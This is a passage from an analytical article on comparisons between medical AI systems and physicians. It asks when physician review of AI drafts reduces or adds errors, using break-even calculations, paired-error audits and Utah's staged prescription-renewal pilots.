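The referees also found weaknesses in AMIE. One sample plan, for a rare tumour that raises blood pressure, did not mention genetic testing. In another case, AMIE's intermediate reasoning included warning a patient with depression about symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were unrelated to the treatment. This error did not reach the final plan. Google argued that inspecting the reasoning helps to find such errors, but the referee replied that some of them would eventually lead to a wrong answer. A physician who reviews only the finished plan would not know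 how often the system had come close to a mistake.

Google also tested AMIE on multiple-choice questions about medicines. A newer version, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 each correctly answered 76.3% of the questions based on US drug labels when they could consult the labels. Google had made the questions harder by removing those that an earlier Gemini model could answer unaided.

The result was also soon out of date. At a referee's request, Google repeated the examination as a simulation, with a language model playing the patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any of AMIE's additions, substantially outperformed the version of AMIE in the trial, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models are probably better at this work than the published comparison suggests. But a clinic that buys a system built on a newer model can't assume that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the one the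 specialists rated.

### Real emergency patients

The study of OpenAI's o1 model, which *Science* published in April 2026, came closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran six experiments, one using the records of 76 real emergency department patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suggested, based on a patient's records, that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was inflaming the heart.

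*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* compared second opinions from o1 and physicians on the 76 patients, based on what was known at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is. The model's diagnosis was exact or very close for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for the physicians.

This is the strongest of the four comparisons in one respect, because the patients were real, their cases had not been tidied up for a journal or an examination, and the model's developer did not run the study. However, the physicians who gave second opinions had to work from text, so they couldn't see whether a patient looked grey or was struggling to breathe, which emergency physicians rely on. The model also didn't have to take a history, as a diagnostic chatbot does, because hospital staff had already spoken to the patients and recorded what seemed important.

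The gaps were wider in the written cases. The model scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning and 89% for management, while physicians scored 74% and 34%. Physicians also scored 74% in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, so the researchers probably reused earlier results. That saves money and is reasonable if the cases and scoring are identical, but those physicians did not take part in the new experiment.

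### Microsoft's 83%

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has produced the widest gap with clinicians on difficult cases. It runs several AI agents that play members of a medical team and challenge each other's conclusions. Microsoft tested it on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published because they are hard to diagnose. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis.

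The physicians' score depended heavily on what they could consult. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint behind the "four times" claim, they got 20% of the cases right. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. For the version published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft added physicians who could use reference materials. They scored 36%, against 22% for those without, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). MAI-DxO scored 83%, almost four times the score of the physicians without reference materials but only a little over twice that of the physicians with them.

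The remaining gap is large, but patients with such puzzling illnesses would normally see a specialist or a team. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the comparison included neither. It also reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, reached 78.9%. The team of agents added about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to roughly $5,400 per case. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, which anyone can use without Microsoft's system.

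#### The emergency cases

On 325 more typical cases from a hospital's emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, Microsoft chose only patients who had been admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. It left out people who were sent home and those who went straight to intensive care. As in AMIE's examination, neither the physicians nor the AI had to decide whether anything was wrong.

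The cases came from real patients, but the consultations were simulated. Software answered questions from each patient's file, and if the file had no answer, it could supply one that nobody had observed in the patient. Microsoft had clinicians check the reference diagnosis in 71 of the cases, and they corrected 13. If the unchecked cases had errors at a similar rate, some of the AI and physician answers that Microsoft marked wrong were probably right.

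Microsoft scored the final diagnosis and the estimated cost of reaching it, but not whether the treatment would have been safe. It also built both the system and the test. A study with Beth Israel Deaconess, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their usual care, may settle some of these doubts.

### The four comparisons side by side

| Comparison | How the physicians worked | Patients | Correct diagnosis or appropriate plan, AI against physicians | Who ran it |
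|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, first OSCE | Text chat, two practice sessions | Actors, 159 scenarios | 78% against 66% | Google |
| AMIE, disease management | Text chat over three visits | Actors, 100 scenarios | 95% against 72% (first-visit plan) | Google |
| o1, emergency patients | Second opinion from written records | 76 real patients' records | 67.1% against 55.3% | Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess |
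| MAI-DxO, journal cases | Simulated case, with reference materials | 304 published cases | 83% against 36% | Microsoft |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Simulated case | 325 admitted patients' records | 80% against 47% | Microsoft |

The gap between the AI and physicians was smallest in the two comparisons where physicians either interviewed an actor once or read real records, and widest on cases chosen for their difficulty. A model that has read far more case reports than any generalist has an advantage on rare diseases, so the size of the gap depends at least as much on the cases as on the physicians. None of the figures measures how often the AI would be right in a clinic.

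### What a diagnosis score leaves out

The ClinTraj audit found that a system can name the right disease and still put the patient at risk. An average can also hide a few dangerous answers, such as the two unsafe AMIE plans in the Boston study. Physician review is meant to stop these answers.

#### Rating the harm of advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) directly assessed the potential harm of advice from 31 language models. The team took 100 real cases in which a primary care physician at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, and compiled 4,249 possible actions for them, such as ordering a blood test or sending the patient to the emergency department. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated how much harm could result from taking or omitting each action. The team then compared the models' advice with these ratings. It took no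 money from any company whose model it tested.

The worst model gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. These figures are probably conservative, because an error counted as severe only if all raters for that case agreed. All but one of the models had come out within the previous year, but companies have since replaced many of them, and current ones may do better.

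Omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test or follow-up, accounted for 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors, and reviewers tend to miss them. Models that rarely suggested doubtful actions also left out necessary ones, and moderately cautious models were the safest. Physicians who shorten a chatbot's plan during review, as they did in Google's trial, may make it less safe by introducing omissions.

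Wu and colleagues included an imaginary model that always reassured the patient and recommended no tests or treatment. Its advice could have caused severe harm in more than a quarter of cases, a higher rate than any real model's. A flawed chatbot may therefore be safer than no advice for someone who can't see a doctor, at least for problems serious enough that a physician would consult a specialist.

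Ten internists answered a subset of 30 cases, using the internet and medical databases but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety, a measure that weights each error by its severity. But the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models, so whether AI is safer than a generalist depends on which model the clinic uses. The comparison may slightly favor the AI, because the list of possible actions came from eight language models and might omit a sensible step that only a physician would think of.

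A clinic can't reliably identify the safer models from their general test scores. Safety was moderately correlated with two general benchmarks but had no significant correlation with MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues also had a second and a third model revise the first one's advice to reduce harm. The best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models, and teams did better when their models came from different companies. This supports having a second model check a draft before the physician sees it, although Wu and colleagues did not test that with physicians.

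#### Patients who are not actors

In NOHARM, physicians wrote the questions that the models received. Patients who write to a chatbot themselves may leave out important details or misunderstand the answer. Bean and colleagues studied this in a randomised study with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read a short account of an illness, imagined it was theirs, and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could talk to one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

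When the researchers gave the accounts directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some gave the model incomplete information, and others did not take up a correct suggestion from the model.

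The study used general-purpose chatbots from 2024, which mostly waited for the user to volunteer information. A system like AMIE, which conducts an interview, should get more information from a patient. The participants were also well, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. Still, Bean and colleagues found that tests with a simulated patient did not predict the failures of real users, which weakens any safety claim that relies on actors with medical training.

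Physician review helps with only part of this problem. A physician can notice that a history seems incomplete and ask for more. But the physician approves the message before the patient reads it, so they can't know whether the patient will understand that "seek urgent care" means tonight.

### Would a reviewer notice the errors?

The comparisons measure how often physicians and models are right, but oversight depends on whether they are wrong about the same patients. In the o1 study, the model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 emergency cases and the physicians missed it in 34. The published percentages don't show how many cases both missed. If the physicians diagnosed all 25 of the model's missed cases correctly, they would be excellent reviewers. If all 25 were among the 34 that the physicians also missed, they would have had little chance of correcting any of them.

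The truth is probably somewhere in between. MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 journal cases wrong. If the generalists were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they would have diagnosed about 18 of them correctly. They would probably have diagnosed fewer, since a case that GPT-5 gets wrong is likely to be hard for a generalist too.

The physicians' scores, however, give only a rough idea of how many errors they would catch as reviewers. A physician may recognise that a draft doesn't fit the patient's story without being able to name the right disease. Physicians may also give up a correct answer when the model contradicts them, as happened in Chanda's dermatology study.

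Critics of these comparisons are right that a generalist typing to a stranger, or working alone on a rare disease, is a weak standard for medical care. Physicians in Google's later test, who could see and hear the patient, did at least as well as the AI in every area. Outperforming physicians in text chat therefore does not show that a chatbot is safer than a visit to the doctor. These conditions are, however, fairly realistic for a reviewer, who is often a generalist reading a text conversation with a patient they have never met. Studies that handicap physicians in these ways are weaker evidence about whether AI could replace them, but may be better evidence of how they would perform as reviewers.

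Like Biro's team, Wu and colleagues worry that more reliable models will make reviewers complacent. But a drop in errors could easily outweigh a drop in the share that reviewers catch. If a model's serious errors fell from ten in 100 cases to four, and physicians caught a quarter of them instead of half, the number that reached patients would still drop from five to three.

Researchers could answer much of the safety question from data they already have. In a study where physicians and a model diagnose the same cases, they can count how often the physician was right when the model was wrong, and publish that number next to the average accuracy of each. They could then show physicians the model's wrong answers and record how many the physicians reject.

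## When does review improve on the model, and when does it make things worse?

A physician who catches half of a model's errors can still leave patients worse off, because the same physician also changes some drafts that were right. Whether review helps on balance depends on how often each of these things happens. Let p be the share of the model's drafts that are wrong, s the share of wrong drafts that the physician corrects, and f the share of right drafts that the physician spoils. The errors left after review are the ones the physician failed to correct plus the ones the physician added:

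error after review = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate is p, so review helps only if it removes more errors, ps, than it adds, (1 − p)f.

### The break-even point

A hypothetical reviewer corrects half of the wrong drafts (s = 0.5) and introduces errors into one in 20 correct drafts (f = 0.05). The table shows the results when this reviewer checks 1,000 drafts from three models of different quality.

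| Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 100 | 40 | 140 (14%) |
| 80 (8%) | 40 | 46 | 86 (8.6%) |
| 20 (2%) | 10 | 49 | 59 (5.9%) |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but better models leave fewer errors to correct and more correct drafts to spoil. The gains and losses from review cancel out when p equals f/(s + f), about 9.1% for this reviewer.

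The break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to s, so a clinic can lower it by reducing f or raising s. A reviewer who caught every wrong draft but spoiled one right draft in 20 would break even when 4.8% of drafts were wrong, and so would one who caught only half of the wrong drafts but spoiled one right draft in 40. Discouraging needless edits may well be easier than getting reviewers to catch more errors, since physicians missed many planted errors even when they had plenty of time.

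Both s and f probably change as the model improves. Suppose a newer model reduces wrong drafts from ten in 100 to four, but complacency cuts the share that reviewers catch from half to a quarter, while they still introduce errors into 5% of the right drafts. Errors after review fall from 9.5 to 7.8 per 100, so patients are better off with the newer model. But they would be better off still without the review, which raises the newer model's errors from 4 to 7.8 per 100.

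We don't know whether physicians' attention falls this way, but an AI reviewer's did in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on checking financial statements. The reviewer, a Claude model, could look up figures before judging a draft and was told how often drafts were wrong. In 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. The instructions included the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the model was weighing those costs rather than losing concentration. A busy physician might do the same less explicitly.

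Complacency can also reduce f. A physician who approves everything without reading it neither corrects errors nor introduces them, so the error rate stays the same as the model's. This is a poor use of a physician, but for a model below the break-even point, approving everything unread produces fewer errors than conscientious editing does.

### When some errors matter more than others

The formula counts a needless blood test and a missed haemorrhage as one error each. Counting minor and grave errors separately can change whether review appears to help. In the 8% row, suppose that 10 of the 80 wrong drafts contain a grave error and 70 a minor one. The reviewer corrects eight of the grave errors and 32 of the minor ones, but introduces one grave and 45 minor errors into correct drafts. Review then raises the total number of errors from 80 to 86 but reduces the number of grave errors from 10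 to three.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Grave errors | 10 | 3 |
| Minor errors | 70 | 83 |
| All errors | 80 | 86 |

Review lowers average accuracy because it adds 13 minor errors, but it also removes seven grave ones. It is worth having if a grave error counts for at least twice as much as a minor one, and most people would say it counts for far more. In general, review reduces harm if ps times the average harm of the errors it removes exceeds (1 − p)f times the average harm of the errors it adds. At p = 0.08, the removed errors need to be only about 15% more harmful than the added ones.

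This is a good argument for keeping review even when the model is more accurate than the physician, but it assumes that physicians are better at catching grave errors than minor ones. If the reviewer had corrected only two of the ten grave errors and had deleted a necessary warning from three sound drafts, the number of grave errors would have risen to 11. This is plausible because most severe errors in models' advice are omissions, which reviewers are prone to miss. A clinic would have to measure s and f separately for dangerous errors before relying on this argument.

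### Errors that both make

Shared errors, which the physician would also have made alone, limit how high s can be, however carefully the physician reads. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a hospital should judge a clinical AI tool partly by whether it fails on the same cases as the hospital's clinicians.

Physicians may catch a model's errors because the two tend to err for different reasons. Physicians make mistakes when they are tired or swayed by a diagnosis they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, and may change their answer when the same findings are reordered. But different causes can still produce errors in the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The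 versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models also learn from text that physicians wrote, and may have picked up physicians' habits along with their knowledge.

#### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard. Their worked example supposes 1,000 cases with these results:

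| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

In the example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% of 7.5%). Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

The result of review depends on how the physician resolves disagreements with the model. A physician who always substitutes their own judgement errs in 9.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the model alone. A reviewer who always recognises the right answer when either party has it errs only in the 1.5% of cases that both get wrong. Only the model is right in 8% of cases, and only the physician is right in 6%. When exactly one is right, a reviewer therefore has to pick the right side more than 57% of the time to improve on the model, and tossing a coin would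 raise the error rate to 8.5%. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second clinician who has seen neither answer, because deferring to either party would reduce the independence the audit measures. In their example, at least 140 patients in 1,000 would need a second opinion.

If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital must audit about 1,000 cases to expect ten such events. Amoei and colleagues call this a minimum for detecting harm, not a basis for estimating it precisely. Showing that errors are independent takes far more cases. They suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. With the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000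 cases and 60% with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, such a pair would share about seven errors, but by a rough calculation the hospital would have to find no more than two to be confident that the true rate was under the limit.

Few clinics could have experts settle the right answer in 20,000 cases, but a smaller audit can still give a rough count of how many of the model's errors a physician would have recognised. Amoei and colleagues also want a separate, stricter limit on seriously harmful errors that the model and clinicians share. They would repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, since people may behave differently once they have seen its answer. They would also keep counting after adoption, because an update can make a model more accurate on average while moving its remaining errors into cases that clinicians also get wrong. Their proposal is conceptual, and they know of no hospital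 that has published such a table for a language model using the hospital's own cases.

### A test on lung slides

A trial of a different kind of AI recorded all the data needed for such a table. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PulmoFoundation, a model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without. Their tasks included deciding whether tissue taken during an operation was malignant and identifying the organ in which a tumour had begun.

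The pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings without the model and 91.7% with it, and they worked faster with it. But the model's predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, and none of the eight pathologists matched that overall, even with the predictions on screen. The trial's supplementary figures allow a breakdown by who was wrong:

| Model's prediction | Same pathologist without AI | Readings | Final answer wrong with AI |
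|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 797 | 324 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 82 |

The model was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of these (77.5%) the pathologist's final answer matched the wrong prediction. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 are clear evidence of automation bias. The model may also have misled pathologists in a few of the 81, because half of the pathologists read each case with the model first and could have remembered its answer when they read the case without it a month later, although Guo and colleagues found no significant sign of such carryover.

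When PulmoFoundation was wrong, pathologists who had been right without AI kept their answer in 22 of 34 readings (65%), almost exactly the same rate as Chanda's physicians. The larger problem was that the model and the pathologist were both wrong in 86 readings, when about 20 would be expected if their errors had been independent. PulmoFoundation would fail the audit badly under the limit that Amoei and colleagues suggest, yet it made the pathologists considerably more accurate. The limit tests whether the physician can serve as an independent check on the model, and a model that fails this test can still give valuable advice.

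#### What the trial implies for review

If the pathologists are treated as reviewers of the model, s was 21.7%, because they ended up right in 26 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. They ended up wrong in 344 of the 5,144 readings where it was right, so f was 6.7%. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. This model was wrong 2.3% of the time, so the pathologists' final decisions raised the error rate to 8.3%.

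In 324 of the 344 readings, the pathologist made a mistake both without AI and with the model's correct prediction on the screen. So the main problem was too little reliance on the model, even though the pathologists followed most of its wrong predictions. Both can happen because a pathologist who believes in a wrong diagnosis will reject a prediction that contradicts it and accept one that matches it.

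Limiting review to doubtful cases would not have made it more accurate than the model alone. All 120 wrong predictions were among the 242 cases where the model was least confident, but in those cases the model was still right 93.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the pathologists using it.

The estimate of s is fragile because the 120 readings came from only 15 cases, each seen by eight pathologists. The value of p also applies only to these tasks. The same model was wrong for 103 of 386 consecutive patients on a task outside the trial, predicting from the tumour alone whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. So a clinic could be well below the break-even point for one use of a model and well above it for another.

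#### How many of a model's errors could a physician recognise?

In the worked example by Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is right in 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong. Two studies found lower figures. Pathologists, working without AI, were right in 34 of the 120 readings (28%) where PulmoFoundation was wrong. In Chanda's dermatology study, physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 decisions (52%) where the model was wrong, though the questions were multiple-choice, which makes a right answer easier to reach.

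*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) compared physicians and several language models on 2,133 written cases. Depending on the model, its list of diagnoses omitted the correct one in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. This is the best evidence that physicians and models make different errors. But the models were much weaker than current ones, and a stronger model's errors may be concentrated in cases that physicians also find hard.

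Two smaller studies suggest that physicians tend to miss the cases that models miss. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and physicians of two levels of seniority on 40 cases. The model was right in 36, and in the other four most physicians in each group were also wrong. Even a reviewer who always chose correctly between the model's answer and the majority answer of either group would have done no better than the model alone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 150 primary care cases, which are closer to a chatbot's work. All five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered missed it too. One of the five, Doctorina, missed 27 cases, and at least one of the other four was right in 19 of them. A second model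 might therefore flag many errors that a physician would not, although someone would still have to decide which model to believe.

### Physicians with a model against the model alone

Two early trials with GPT-4 started much of the argument about whether physicians add anything to a strong model. In one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in late 2023. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those with only their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Part of the gap came from how well people used the tool. The researchers had refined the instructions for the model when it worked alone, while the physicians, many of whom had rarely used a chatbot, wrote their own.

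The cases also included physical examination and laboratory results, so the model relied on information clinicians had gathered, as in the study of emergency records. A chatbot interviewing a patient at home would probably make more errors.

The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered decisions about treatment and testing. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases that presented information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. Using the model raised physicians' scores to about its own level but not above it, and they spent about two minutes longer per case than the control group. Raters found that a similar share of answers could cause severe harm in both groups, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

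A trial with the newer GPT-5 found an even wider gap between the model and its users than was found with GPT-4. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 37.2% of unaided answers, 57.5% of answers from clinicians who saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% of GPT-5's own answers. Wrong suggestions did almost no harm, since only one of the 69 answers that started out right became wrong after the clinician saw an incorrect suggestion.

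The gap arose because clinicians rejected correct advice. In 178 answers, the clinician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the clinician accepted the correction in only 85. Even if GPT-5 was also right in all 69 answers where the clinician was initially right, clinicians rejected 93 of its 247 correct diagnoses, an f of about 38%. At that rate, their final decisions would have contained more errors than GPT-5 made alone, even if they had caught all its mistakes.

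These trials overstate the harm of review before release in one respect. The physicians wrote the final answer themselves, so if they did nothing, their own diagnosis stood. In review before release, the model's diagnosis stands by default, so both f and s should be lower. How much lower is unclear, but the reviewers in Google's trial still lowered the diagnostic ratings of g-AMIE's drafts more often than they raised them.

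#### What the pooled studies add

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the research published up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible studies. Clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 points higher on diagnosis and management than clinicians without one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). That estimate comes from two studies, and a new study's result might fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently beat it. The meta-analysis therefore does not support the assumption that adding a physician always improves on the model, but it has too few studies to establish that adding one usually makes things worse.

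The larger reviews cover more than language models. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, many of them not medical. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a moderate gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small loss. Medical Economics reports that the combination improved results where people outperformed the AI and made them worse where the AI outperformed people.

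The formula would predict this pattern. When people are stronger than the AI, p is high and they tend to recognise its errors. When the AI is stronger, they have few errors to fix and many correct answers that they might overrule.

### Should review shrink as models pass physicians?

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), argues that it should. The essay says language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease, so having a physician correct such a model is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports Emanuel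 and colleagues as saying that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among experts. The kidney specialists who rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses fit this pattern.

They also expect physicians' skills to decline with disuse, which would lower s further, and cite chess as a precedent. For some years after computers passed the best human players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 that was no longer true.

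The essay has weaknesses that its authors partly concede. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It also notes that the essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies showing no clear advantage for AI, because nearly all of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That criticism is fair, but several models in the essay's own evidence are also out of date.

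The American Medical Association takes the opposite position. John Whyte, its chief executive, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether a patient with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency department. Like two of the essay's authors, the association has an interest in the answer, since it represents physicians. But at least three separate arguments for keeping review don't depend on the association's opinion.

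#### Independence

Two readers who make mistakes on different cases can protect patients better than either alone, even if one is weaker. In the audit's worked example, a clinician with a higher error rate than the model could in principle help remove four fifths of the model's errors. This requires the physician to judge the case without relying on the model's answer, and someone to resolve the disagreements well. A physician who starts from the model's finished draft and looks for something to change is not very independent of the model.

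*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. One explanation is that relying on the AI improves results whenever the AI is the better diagnostician. The arrangement with the highest average score may therefore leave the physician least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

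#### Context

The best plan often depends on facts missing from the case description. The second GPT-4 trial gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be right for someone unlikely to come back for follow-up, a scan for someone who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. A model can handle these cases if it has the facts, but somebody has to find them out.

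A physician who has treated the patient for years may already know relevant facts that the chatbot doesn't. A reviewer who has never met the patient and sees only the transcript usually knows no more than the chatbot did, apart from local matters such as which clinic can see the patient this week. The reviewer's extra context is therefore a better argument for review by the patient's own doctor than for review by whoever is on duty.

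#### Physical examination

A physician who presses on the abdomen or listens to the chest obtains information that the model never had. The exam can expose an error that the physician and the model both made because they lacked the same finding, and that rereading could not reveal. Emanuel and colleagues accept that many medical tasks still depend on physical procedures, and they limit their claim to cognitive tasks.

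This argument suggests that a physician who reviews only a transcript should be able to send the patient for an examination and should know when to do so. A reviewer who rewrites a sound differential diagnosis but never requests an examination is doing the task at which physicians now compare worst with the models, and is leaving out the examination, which the models cannot provide.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues from medicine's long experience with quality measurement that doing better on a measurable step does not necessarily mean better care. He cites the randomised trial in Kenya, where AI improved the notes but did not reduce treatment failure. The same caution applies to physician review as much as to autonomous AI, because adding a physician is also a step that may or may not help patients. None of these trials compared how patients fared when some received a chatbot's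 reviewed advice and others its unreviewed advice.

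## How much review is enough, and when can it be reduced?

Review takes physicians' time even when it removes more errors than it adds. In Google's trial, reviewing a draft took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, so a physician who could hold 20 consultations in a day could review about 33 drafts instead. That helps a busy clinic but would not make up for a severe shortage of doctors.

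Larger gains require physicians to review fewer of the cases. A physician who reviewed only one draft in ten could cover about 333 patients in the same day. The real figure would be lower because the model has to pass some patients to a physician. If 5% of patients also needed a full consultation, the physician could cover about 182. Once review is light, the number of patients a physician can cover depends heavily on how often the model passes patients on.

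### Utah's staged schemes

Utah has published rules for reducing review in stages. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and a licensing agency can agree to relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions. The medical pilots are narrower than a diagnostic chatbot, and most only renew existing prescriptions, but the state still has to decide when a physician can stop checking every case.

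#### Renewing prescriptions

The first company was Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It works under a contract that Doctronic signed with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

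The agreement reduces review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal after it is sent. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The second phase spares patients a wait but saves physicians little time, so most of the gain in capacity comes in the third.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to report how often physicians agree with its software but sets no minimum rate. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Before monthly random sampling begins, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

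The state has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. The phase originally required 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office still has to approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. However, 250 prescriptions may represent considerably fewer than 250 patients, because many patients return right away to renew a second or third medicine, according to Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

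#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

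The 97% is generous because only the disagreements got a second opinion. The second physician could overrule a colleague's doubts but not a colleague's approval. Both physicians also relied on the information the software had gathered, so their approval can't show whether the software missed an important question. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. Much of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary variation between physicians, but physicians can also agree on a renewal that is wrong.

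The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals it made on clinical grounds overcautious. Overcaution is acceptable in a first phase, but it limits how much physician work the software saves. If physicians handled every declined request and checked a tenth of the approved ones, they would still see about 35% of all requests.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited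 patients.

#### The objections

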